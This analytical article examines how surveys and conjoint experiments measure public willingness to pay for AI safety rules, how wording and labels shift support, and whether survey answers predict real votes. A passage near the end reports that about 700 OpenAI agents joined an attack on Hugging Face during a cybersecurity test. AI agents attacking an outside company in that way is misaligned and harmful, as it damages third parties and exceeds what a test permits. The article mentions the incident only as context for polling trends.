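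Researchers can estimate such a curve without a conjoint survey by randomly assigning each respondent one amount and asking whether she would support the rule at that cost. Economists call this method contingent valuation and often use it to put a price on things like clean rivers. With 2,000 people and four amounts, 500 people see each version. The survey could then reliably detect differences between two versions of about 9 points when support is near 50%, and about 6 points when it is near 90%. It would easily distinguish the two countries at six months but would probably miss the drop from 89% to 86%.

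Varying the stated amount of a cost also helps separate the effect of its size from the effect of mentioning it. "Even if it slows innovation" is partly an argument against the rule, like the cost arguments Gallego and Kuo tested. When Fathom mentioned ceding control, some respondents may have reacted to an objection that hadn't occurred to them, rather than to how much control the country would lose. If everyone reads about a delay and only its length varies, everyone gets the same objection, so any difference between the groups comes from the length.

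Support sometimes stays the same whatever amount the question states. If 80% of respondents support a rule whether it delays models by a month or by ten years, they may want it however long the delay, or they may have ignored the number. Researchers wouldn't notice this ambiguity if the question stated no amount. Asking some respondents to explain their answers would help show which explanation is right.

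It also matters whether taxpayers, workers or technology companies pay for testing, because people may accept higher costs if companies bear them. A researcher studying delay could therefore combine a three-month wait with a cost to households, such as $100 less in income this year.

Seeing trade-offs may change people's priorities as well as reveal them. An and Zhu (2026), in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, registered a conjoint experiment that tests this using AI traffic management, where collecting more data might make roads safer. Respondents rate the importance of three policy objectives before and after the experiment, and a control group reads only a neutral description with no trade-offs. If the two groups end up with different priorities, conjoint results would describe people who have just spent several minutes thinking about trade-offs. Those results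 could then predict opinion in a referendum after a long campaign better than opinion on a law that hardly anybody hears about.

### What people would give up for each rule

For **testing**, surveys suggest that people accept a trade-off described in words, but apparently none has measured how large a trade-off they would accept. The closest case is Fathom's finding that 86% valued trust and verification even if it meant slower innovation. Fathom wants third-party experts to have a role in AI oversight, so this finding helps its case, though it also published less favorable figures on international control. In Britain, *UK Compass* gave people six choices between safety and economic opportunity, including one about independent oversight, and they chose safety every time. Because the wording was fixed, their answers don't show how much opportunity they thought they were giving up. Neither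 survey asked whether people would accept less income or a longer wait to have a government tester instead of a private one.

There is even less evidence on **disclosure**. Verasight found 89% support for publishing safety-test results, but it stated no cost, and no other survey described here attached one to the same rule. *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, a registered British study of social-care software, could show how many mistakes people would accept in return for openness. But openness there means that parents and social workers can understand a program, while a disclosure law for frontier AI requires a developer to publish what it knows about its model's dangers. The costs also differ, because publishing test results may help competitors or show criminals what a model can do, and a slower rollout doesn't capture either cost.

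**Deployment limits** have the most evidence. Ehret's respondents took jobs into account when they decided which system to ban, and large majorities of Americans and Britons say they would wait for safer AI. As with the other rules, though, none of these studies estimated how many dollars or months people would give up to stop or slow the release of a frontier model.

Measuring how a stated cost changes support for deployment limits will take more care than for the other two rules, because delay is part of what a deployment limit does. Some people may prefer a six-month staged release to a three-month one because it allows more time for safety checks, while others may prefer three months because they want the product sooner. If the two groups are the same size, the length of the delay will seem not to matter. Researchers therefore need a separate cost, such as a reduction in household income,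 to find out how much each group would pay for the release length it prefers.

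## What experiments on names and wording have found

No published experiment seems to have shown everyone the same AI rules but called them "AI safety" rules for some people and "pro-innovation" rules for others, or a "pause" for some and a "ban" for others. Researchers have varied the names of the technology and of a bill's sponsor, and climate researchers have compared two names for the same charge. Most other studies changed the name together with something else, such as the rule itself, the alternative on offer or the facts people read first.

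Safe to Say, a service that tests political messages on simulated audiences, says that switching "ban" to "standards" moved support by 9 to 20 points in a study of 60,000 people. But a ban forbids what a standard allows under certain conditions, so people who support only the standard may be responding to the policy rather than the word. The service also advises clients to avoid the label "AI safety" because the term is becoming partisan. That may be true, but only a test with identical rules could show that the label itself reduces support.

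### Experiments that change only a name

A 2018 American survey asked 2,000 people how strongly they agreed that a technology should be "carefully managed". Each person read about "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", chosen at random. On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree), the average for "AI" was 1.49. The average was 0.09 lower for "robots" (95% interval for the difference, −0.19 to 0.01) and 0.03 lower for "AI and robots" (−0.11 to 0.05).

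These intervals rule out a dramatic effect, but a drop of 0.19 could still matter. It could mean that 19% of respondents moved from "totally agree" to "tend to agree", which few politicians would notice, or that nearly 10% moved from "tend to agree" to "tend to disagree", which counts as two steps because the scale has no midpoint. The statement was also easy to accept, and when 82% of people agree that something needs careful management, a better name can't raise agreement much.

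The names did change which products people had in mind. The same survey asked which of ten products, such as virtual assistants and industrial robots, use "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Each person again saw only one of these terms. Answers differed significantly by term for nine of the ten products. So people might expect an "AI bill" and a "robotics bill" to cover different products, even if they support managing both technologies about equally.

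Verasight's question about a publicly owned fund, asked with and without Bernie Sanders's name, is still the closest thing to a label test on an actual AI policy. Adding his name lowered overall support by 5 points, with an interval of roughly 0 to 10 points. Among Republicans, it lowered support by 11 points, with an interval of about 3 to 19 points, assuming Republicans made up about a third of each half of the sample.

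The data barely support the conclusion that the name moved Republicans more than everyone else. Under the same assumption, support among other respondents fell by about 2 points, from 74% to 72%, so the gap between the two effects is 9 points, give or take 10. Even a clear gap might come from what the name led respondents to infer about the policy's content.

### "Tax" and "offset"

The best evidence that one word can divide partisans comes from climate policy. In an experiment at Columbia University, 337 Americans chose between two airline tickets. The dearer one included a charge that would pay for cutting carbon dioxide emissions. Everyone read the same explanation of the charge, except that half of them saw the word "tax" wherever the others saw "offset". The next table shows how many chose the dearer ticket. (The intervals are approximate, because they assume that Republicans and independents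 made up the same proportions as in an earlier experiment by the same team.)

| | "Offset" | "Tax" | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Democrats** | 64% | 62% | 2 points | −15 to 19 |
| **Independents** | 63% | 37% | 26 points | 9 to 43 |
| **Republicans** | 58% | 26% | 32 points | 12 to 52 |

The team concluded that the word had no effect on Democrats, but with only 131 Democrats, the experiment could have missed an effect of 15 points or more. The evidence is stronger that the word affected Republicans more than Democrats, since the two effects differ by 30 points, with an interval from about 4 to 56.

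The earlier experiment, with 245 people and four products, produced a similar pattern. Among Republicans, 53% chose the more expensive product when the charge was called an "offset", and 13% did when it was called a "tax". But each group also read a different sentence about the purpose of the charge, so the name was not the only difference. The airline experiment removed that sentence.

It also recorded what people were thinking. Participants typed their thoughts one at a time before they gave their final choice, then marked which ticket each thought supported. The team expected people to look first for reasons to pick the option that sounds better, and to find fewer reasons for the other option afterwards. They measured the order with

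score = 2 × (MR_cheap − MR_dear) / n

where MR is the median position of the thoughts supporting each ticket and n is the number of thoughts. If someone lists two reasons for the dearer ticket and then two for the cheaper one, the median positions are 1.5 and 3.5, and the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1. The reverse order gives −1.

With the word "tax", Democrats scored highest, followed by independents and then Republicans, which means Republicans tended to think of reasons for the cheaper ticket sooner. With "offset", the parties did not differ significantly. Accounting for the order and balance of thoughts reduced the party difference under "tax" by a little over a quarter. These results fit the theory, but some people may have picked a ticket as soon as they saw the word and then listed reasons for their choice.

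Here too, people may have inferred different things from the names. They read the same explanation of the charge, but a person may assume that the government will waste the revenue from a tax, or that an offset fully cancels the emissions from her flight.

The effect probably won't be the same size for AI bills. Participants in the first experiment also rated whether the charge should be mandatory, which is closer to supporting a law than choosing a ticket is. Among people who weren't Democrats, the name shifted these ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations. For product choices, the corresponding figures were 1.3 among independents and 2.0 among Republicans.

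The partisan pattern may not carry over to AI policy either. Republicans had disliked taxes for decades before they were asked about a carbon tax. Few terms in AI policy have that kind of history, so "guardrails" or "pre-release review" may not trigger an automatic reaction yet. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, found broad bipartisan support for early AI policy and attributes it partly to the absence of established partisan cues.

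The parties divide much more sharply when a question about AI regulation names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans in February and March 2026 and found that 73% of Democrats, but only 8% of Republicans, thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey, with gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. But it is far larger than the single-digit gaps between the parties on most AI rules when the question mentions no politician. The question compares two politicians, not two names for a rule, so it can't show how much a sponsor's name would change support for a bill. It does suggest that researchers who expect a partisan reaction should test sponsors before they test words like "safety".

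### A pause in three wordings

In April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 American citizens one of three questions about it:

| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| **Only asks about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development"** | 57% | 22% |
| **First mentions the open letter and its fear of "profound risks"** | 61% | 19% |
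| **Also mentions critics and the benefits they expect from AI** | 60% | 20% |

Every version uses the word "pause", so the experiment tests arguments. We can't tell from it whether a "ban" or a "moratorium" of the same length would have been less popular.

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but with about 333 people per version, the survey was too small to show this. Mentioning the letter raised support by 4 points, with an interval from about −3.5 to 11.5. Adding the critics lowered it by 1 point, with an interval from about −8 to 6. Both intervals include an effect of 8 points, which would be enough to turn 54% support into 46%, so an equivalence test would fail to confirm that wording has little effect. Reliably detecting a 4-point effect would have required about 7,100 people across the three groups.

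YouGov's first poll, held earlier that month, shows why comparing separate surveys is a poor substitute for a random split. It asked 20,810 adults the question with the letter and found 69% support. The second poll used the same wording and found 61%, a drop too large to be chance. The drop could have occurred because the first poll came closer to the letter's release, had different questions before this one, or included adults who weren't citizens.

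Another American survey, which said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, estimated support at 51%. The softer wording may not explain why this is lower than YouGov's 60%, because YouGov's own results differed by about as much between two polls with identical wording. Fathom's finding of 83% support for slowing artificial general intelligence is also weak evidence that "slowing" is a far more popular word than "pause", because Fathom asked about a different technology three years later.

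### The same ban against different alternatives

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), the advocacy group whose June 2026 survey the first section introduced, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between approaches to regulation. The wording and the results by party are in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Two of the options were bans, and AIPI paired each ban with two different alternatives while keeping its description the same. The table shows how many voters chose the ban:

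| Ban and alternative | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on more powerful AI, against no regulation** | 63% | 73% | 56% | 60% |
| **The same ban, against guardrails** | 21% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| **Ban on local data centres, against data centres without AI rules** | 57% | 63% | 49% | 59% |
| **The same ban, against data centres with guardrails** | 38% | 44% | 29% | 41% |

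Voters preferred the ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. These results are compatible because many voters probably rank guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of them chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. A headline that "63% want to ban more powerful AI" would match the first result but mislead readers about what those voters prefer.

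AIPI says it used split samples for several topics, but it doesn't report separate group sizes for these questions, so the same voters may have answered both versions. This uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion for the ban on data centres. Even if only half of the sample had answered each version, the interval around the 19-point drop would run from about 11 to 27 points.

That drop was almost the same in every group, at 19 points among Democrats, 20 among Republicans and 18 among independents. The ban on more powerful AI lost more support among Democrats (47 points) than among Republicans (38). The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans in the sample. The 9-point difference between the parties has a margin of error of about 13 points, so they may have reacted alike. This margin allows for the survey's weights and treats the answers to the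 two questions as unrelated.

These results don't show that "guardrails" is a better name than "ban", because each name came with its own policy. The guardrails option mentioned bioweapons and systems that evade human control. The ban option made more powerful AI illegal "for the time being", until research had shown it to be safe, which other pollsters might well have called a pause. AIPI's report describes the winning option as "mandatory standards", but voters saw it under the heading "Regulatory guardrails". If names affect support, voters might have responded differently to "mandatory standards", which the survey didn't use as a heading.

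AIPI could turn this into a label test by keeping the description of the ban and adding the heading "Pause" for a random half of the voters. After weighting, a survey of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more. It would need nearly 5,800 voters to detect a 5-point effect.

AIPI also argues that support for oversight persists across question framings, because it ranged from 59% to 78% in eight questions and always exceeded the alternative by at least 5 to 2. This is good evidence that majorities favour some kind of oversight. But the 19-point range isn't small, and the questions differ in too many ways to explain it. For example, 59% supported government testing for national security risks, while 71% supported a bill that would require safety tests before release. The second question describes a legal requirement, attributes it to Congress and gives different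 arguments. Any of these differences, or others, could explain the 12-point gap.

When a question framed government testing in terms of national security, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported it. The 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it doesn't establish that the frame appeals more to Republicans. The question also included a statement that the federal government is already working with companies, so some Democrats may have been reacting to the Trump administration.

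One AIPI question describes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as a bipartisan bill and names a sponsor from each party, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons. Support was 70% among Republicans and 68% among Democrats. Naming both senators may have prevented a partisan split like the one Sanders's name may have caused, but every respondent saw both names, so there is no comparison group to test this.

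### Texts that add information about AI

Some experiments keep the policy question the same and vary the information people get before answering it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into a control group and four groups that each read a different short text. Two texts described how AI can save energy, for instance in buildings, and two described how much energy AI consumes. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a journalist.

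Participants then rated how likely they were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, from −100 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely). The control group averaged 42. The negative texts raised this by 5.4 points and the positive texts lowered it by 4.2. Only the increase was statistically significant in the team's one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. The two-sided 95% intervals, calculated from the reported p-values, are about −0.1 to 11.0 for the negative texts and −9.8 to 1.4 for the positive texts.

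Support for subsidising heating and cooling systems that use AI changed more. It rose by 15 points after the positive texts, perhaps because they were about energy savings in buildings, which the subsidy would also pay for. It fell by 6 points after the negative texts, but this effect was significant only when the team included control variables.

These texts are frames rather than labels because they gave participants new facts about AI. They shifted beliefs about AI's environmental impact by 29 points in the negative direction and 21 in the positive, several times as much as they shifted support for regulation.

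The comparison between scientists and journalists is closer to a label test, because only the source changed and the content stayed the same. Brodeur and colleagues report that the messenger had little impact. But the negative text raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist and by about 3 points when it came from a journalist (assuming the two groups were equally large). The gap of about 4 points has a margin of error of roughly 6, so the data don't clearly show a source effect, but they can't rule out one as large as the text's average effect.

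Another American experiment, from 2025, had people read articles about either the benefits or the risks of AI. Its researchers also concluded that framing shapes public opinion of the technology. The outcomes included support for developing AI, which differs from support for a particular rule because someone can want AI companies to continue and still want a government to test their models.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), some respondents read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, while others read about Republican candidates doing so. The survey also measured support for a moratorium on powerful AI. The texts named a party as the deceiver rather than as the moratorium's sponsor, and a Republican who supports a moratorium more after reading about Democratic deception might react very differently to one proposed by Democrats.

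In one group of 1,477 respondents, who on average rated the Republican Party far above the Democratic Party, 41% agreed that powerful AI systems should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". That is between the 18% and 56% of Republicans who chose AIPI's ban on more powerful AI. The surveys are two years apart and their wording differs, but the spread is a reason not to quote any one figure as Republican support for a temporary halt.

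A definition of AI can change how people think about it. In a study for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed by the end. The two most effective definitions led more people to see AI as something that detects patterns in data, and fewer to describe it as sentient or conscious. A conjoint survey that introduces frontier AI should therefore give every label group the same introduction. If the "Safety Act" group read about systems that might escape human control and the "Innovation Act" group read about pattern detection, any difference between their answers could come from the descriptions of AI as well as the titles.

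## Whether survey choices predict real support

Even in a well-designed conjoint survey, respondents' choices have no consequences for them and change no law. Switzerland offers a rare chance to compare such choices with real votes, because some municipalities there used to hold secret ballots on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet that listed each applicant's country of origin, age, education, language skills and a few other attributes.

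In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) showed 1,979 Swiss citizens invented applicants with almost the same attributes as the real applicants their municipalities had voted on. Each respondent saw one of five survey designs. The researchers compared 21 attribute effects in the survey with the same effects in the real votes. They also ran one of the designs on students and staff at a university in Zurich.

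| Design | Mean error (points) | Largest error (points) | Match with real votes (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each** | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| **Two applicants in a table, choose one** | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| **Two applicants in text, accept or reject each** | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| **One applicant in a table** | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| **One applicant in text** | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
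| **Students and staff: two in a table, choose one** | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

(The last column is the correlation between the rejection rates that the survey predicts for the real applicants and those calculated from the votes.)

The best design showed respondents two applicants side by side and let them accept or reject each. It closely reproduced the main pattern in the votes, in which applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

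Many of the true effects were close to zero, which makes the mean error of 2 points less impressive. The design that described one applicant in text found no significant effect of origin, yet its mean error was only 4 points. The other two columns are more informative, and the best design leads on both.

Forced choice, the usual format in conjoint surveys about AI rules, did worse, overstating the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. This is another reason to also ask about each package separately.

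Even the best design overestimated overall support. It predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they rejected 37%. A conjoint survey can therefore accurately estimate how much independent testing adds to a bill's appeal and still be wrong about whether the bill would pass.

Part of the difference between designs probably comes from people who accept every applicant. They made up 56% of respondents in the best design and 72% in the one that described a single applicant in text, and their answers don't show which attributes matter. Surveys about AI rules could have the same problem, since most people support most of the rules.

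### Why AI rules lack such a test

Fu and Li argue that the Swiss survey succeeded in large part because respondents considered almost the same attributes as real voters. People forming an opinion on an AI bill don't see its attributes listed in a four-row table. They may hear only who sponsored it, or that a company opposes it.

Swiss voters also judged thousands of applicants with different attributes, so researchers could estimate the effect of each attribute. A referendum on an AI law would produce one result for one package of rules. To estimate the eight basic effects in the example table and the overall level of support, researchers would need at least nine referendums on different packages, even if campaigns and sponsors made no difference.

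Ballot results can at least show how far polls misjudge overall support. The American Prospect (2011) compared 438 survey questions about US state ballot measures between 2003 and 2010 with the outcomes and found an average gap of 7.8 points. Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) describes a study of state ballot initiatives since 1958 that found polls tend to overestimate support for very liberal and very conservative proposals. For example, Data for Progress' *What Can Ballot Initiatives Defending Abortion Rights Tell Us About Public Opinion* reports that abortion initiatives proposed by conservatives did 16 points worse on average than polling suggested.

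One possible explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to keep the existing law when in doubt. This bias could be stronger for AI rules than for abortion, because fewer people have firm views on AI rules. In the Verasight survey, 89% supported independent review, so a 16-point drop would still leave 73% in favor. But a drop of that size could easily erase the 49% to 41% lead that Fathom found for international coordination.

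Most AI rules will come from legislatures, though, not referendums. Data for Progress suggests that some voters don't want to be personally responsible for changing a law, even if they would support the same change from their state legislature. If so, a rule could lose a referendum and still be popular once a legislature enacted it.

### When surveys get the effects wrong

The most worrying counterexample comes from hiring. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers offering apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge very similar applicants in a survey, which 480 completed. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in practice but had almost no effect in the survey.

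Employers might have hidden their discrimination in the survey because it is illegal, but the survey was also wrong about a less sensitive attribute, education. Applicants who had dropped out of college did 5 points worse in the survey than those who had never gone, but about 3 points better in reality, a difference that could be chance. The survey came close to the real overall invitation rate (59%, compared with 54%) but did not match the effects of applicants' attributes, the opposite of the Swiss result.

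Trevor Incerti found an even larger gap in experiments on corruption. Learning that a candidate is corrupt reduces support by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments but has no effect, on average, in field experiments with real elections. Some of the gap may exist because voters in the field never read the information. But it is also easier to reject a corrupt candidate in a survey than to abandon one's party at the polls. A voter who says she would never support a politician opposed to AI testing may also find it hard to abandon her party.

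In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold reviewed 16 validation studies. They found that surveys often identify the right causes of behaviour when acting is a small burden or social norms are weak, although surveys overstate how often people act. Surveys tend to fail when the burden is heavy and norms are strong, as in hiring.

By this standard, a vote on AI rules looks more like the Swiss ballots than like hiring. A single vote rarely decides anything, so a voter can support a costly rule without much personal sacrifice. Conjoint surveys should therefore predict votes on AI rules better than they predict, say, whether people would pay more for an independently tested chatbot.

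### Signing a petition

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement on AI and automation from a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. Respondents then said whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions with matching messages. At the end of the survey, they received a link to the petition they had chosen.

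Almost 43% said they would sign, and 320 people, about 3% of the sample, did. That is about one in fifteen of those who had said yes.

The petitions also ranked differently by actual signatures than by survey choices. The next table compares the signatures from the whole sample with the choices of people in the control group who were willing to sign.

| Petition | Share of stated choices | Share of signatures |
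|---|---|---|
| **Pessimistic: protect workers** | 38% | 36% |
| **Balanced: promote AI and protect workers** | 36% | 52% |
| **Optimistic: promote AI** | 27% | 12% |

The statements changed people's survey choices too little to explain the difference. Some positions apparently attract people who will choose them in a survey but won't put their name to them.

The gap between 43% and 3% exaggerates how insincere people were. Signing meant visiting another website after finishing the survey, and some supporters may not have wanted to sign publicly. The polling company also didn't allow the link to appear right after the question. The petitions were about jobs and automation, so they can't show how many people would act on a rule for frontier AI.

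Still, wanting a policy and acting on it seem to respond to different things. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points but didn't significantly change willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness by about 3 points. (Battiston and colleagues can't link the actual signatures to the statements people read, and their paper has not been through peer review.)

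### Costs that nobody collects

A respondent who accepts $600 less income for independent testing in a survey doesn't have to decide what to stop buying. She may also like to see herself as someone who puts safety first. Economists call the resulting gap between stated and real choices hypothetical bias. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), economists long thought this bias disqualified such surveys, except for measuring things like the value people place on a natural site they may never visit. The paper also cites studies in which careful survey questions gave results similar to those from real choices.

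AI rules resemble the natural site because people can't buy independent testing of all frontier models for themselves. Researchers therefore have no purchases to check the $600 against.

The earlier price formula shows what the bias could do. Suppose people would give money twice as much weight if they really had to pay, so that the coefficient for each $100 rose from 0.10 to 0.20. The price of independent testing would then fall from $600 to

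(0.60 / 0.20) × $100 = $300

The price of public disclosure would fall from $300 to $150, and the price of barring release from $450 to $225. Every price would halve, but independent testing would still be worth twice as much as public disclosure. If the bias affects only how people treat money, a survey's ranking of the rules is more trustworthy than its dollar figures. The ranking would also be less trustworthy if some rules sound more virtuous than others.

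A conjoint table can also make costs more prominent than in real life. Fu and Li cite field experiments in which shoppers bought 8% less when stores displayed prices that included tax, although the tax hadn't changed. If AI rules raised prices slightly across the economy, few voters would notice, so voters might tolerate a higher cost than they accepted in the survey. Conjoint surveys can therefore understate real support as well as overstate it.

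To reduce overstatement, researchers can warn respondents that people tend to exaggerate what they would pay, and ask them to think about what they would cut from their budget. After each choice, they can ask how certain the respondent is and check whether the estimated price falls when they count only confident answers. If legislators will see the results, telling respondents so gives them a reason to answer carefully. These steps may lower the estimated price, but without real payments it is hard to know whether they lower it enough. Removing careless or image-conscious respondents may not help, since it made no difference in the hiring study.

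A stricter test would give each respondent $10 and let her donate part of it to an independent laboratory that tests AI models. Donations would probably understate support for a law, though, because someone may refuse to pay alone for testing that she would gladly fund if everyone had to contribute.

### Whether the survey changes the respondent

An and Zhu plan to test whether trade-offs change people's priorities by having 1,800 people make two choices between AI traffic systems, with a control group of 200. Everyone will rate efficiency, safety and privacy from 1 to 9 before and after. The registry lists an end date of 31 December 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet.

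Because the control group is small, the study can reliably detect only differences between the groups of about 0.4 points or more on the nine-point scale, assuming the change in people's ratings has a standard deviation of 2 points. Two groups of 1,000 would lower this threshold to 0.25 points. Respondents also make only two choices, compared with six or nine in a typical conjoint survey, so finding no change wouldn't show that longer surveys have no effect on ratings.

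People who make the choices read about privacy several more times than the control group does. That alone might make privacy seem more important and change their ratings, even if the trade-offs have no effect. To test this, a third group could read the same descriptions of the traffic systems without choosing between them.

How long any change lasts would also matter. Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their respondents about two months later and found no remaining effect of the political statements on policy preferences. But with roughly 750 people per group, they could reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more. The largest original effect on demand for intervention was 6.7 points, so they could have missed a smaller lasting effect.

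### Trade-offs measured before the summer of 2026

The Swiss survey took place more than ten years after the last of the votes, but attitudes to immigration had stayed fairly stable in between. Opinion on AI is less settled. Navigator Research found that support for more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 66%. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the true rise could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

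The share of people who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress changed more, rising from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October.

Several AI incidents became public during this period. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July. The polls can't show whether such incidents caused the rise in support for regulation. The two figures are ten months apart, so some or all of the rise may have come before July, and other events in those months could have contributed.

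Lundgren and Tallberg, Fathom and Change Research all finished their surveys before the incidents, so their results may no longer describe what people would give up for safety rules. If the incidents made people willing to give up more for every rule, the surveys would understate how much, but the ranking of the rules might still hold. The incidents could also have changed which rules people want. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and a rule that applies only when a model is released might not have prevented it. Someone who concluded this might now care most about how securely developers run their tests, which the example table doesn't include.

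Concern about living costs may have changed less. In October, 61% still put inflation and the cost of living among their top five issues, almost three times as many as chose AI. A rule that visibly lowers household income could therefore meet more resistance than one would expect from the 66% figure.

Researchers can find out by repeating an old survey with exactly the same table. *Issue trade-offs and the politics of representation* (2022) reports such a repeat, of a conjoint experiment on candidates in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, almost two years after the first round. With 2,000 people in each round, an AI survey could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in the effect of independent testing, but it couldn't show whether an incident caused the change.

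### Checking a published survey

A reader can learn a lot about a survey of AI rules from six questions:

1. Can you read the full wording, including the introduction and any definitions of terms such as "staged release"?
2. Did the cost vary in stated amounts, such as $200 and $600, or did the question only say "even if it slows innovation"?
3. Do the effects and prices come with intervals, and do those intervals allow for several answers from the same person?
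4. If the survey divides the public into groups, did the same groups appear in a second sample or in separate halves of the first?
5. If it claims that a label changed support, did everyone see the same rules, and did anyone check what the label led people to assume?
6. Does it name who paid for the survey, and does that sponsor campaign for or against the rules?
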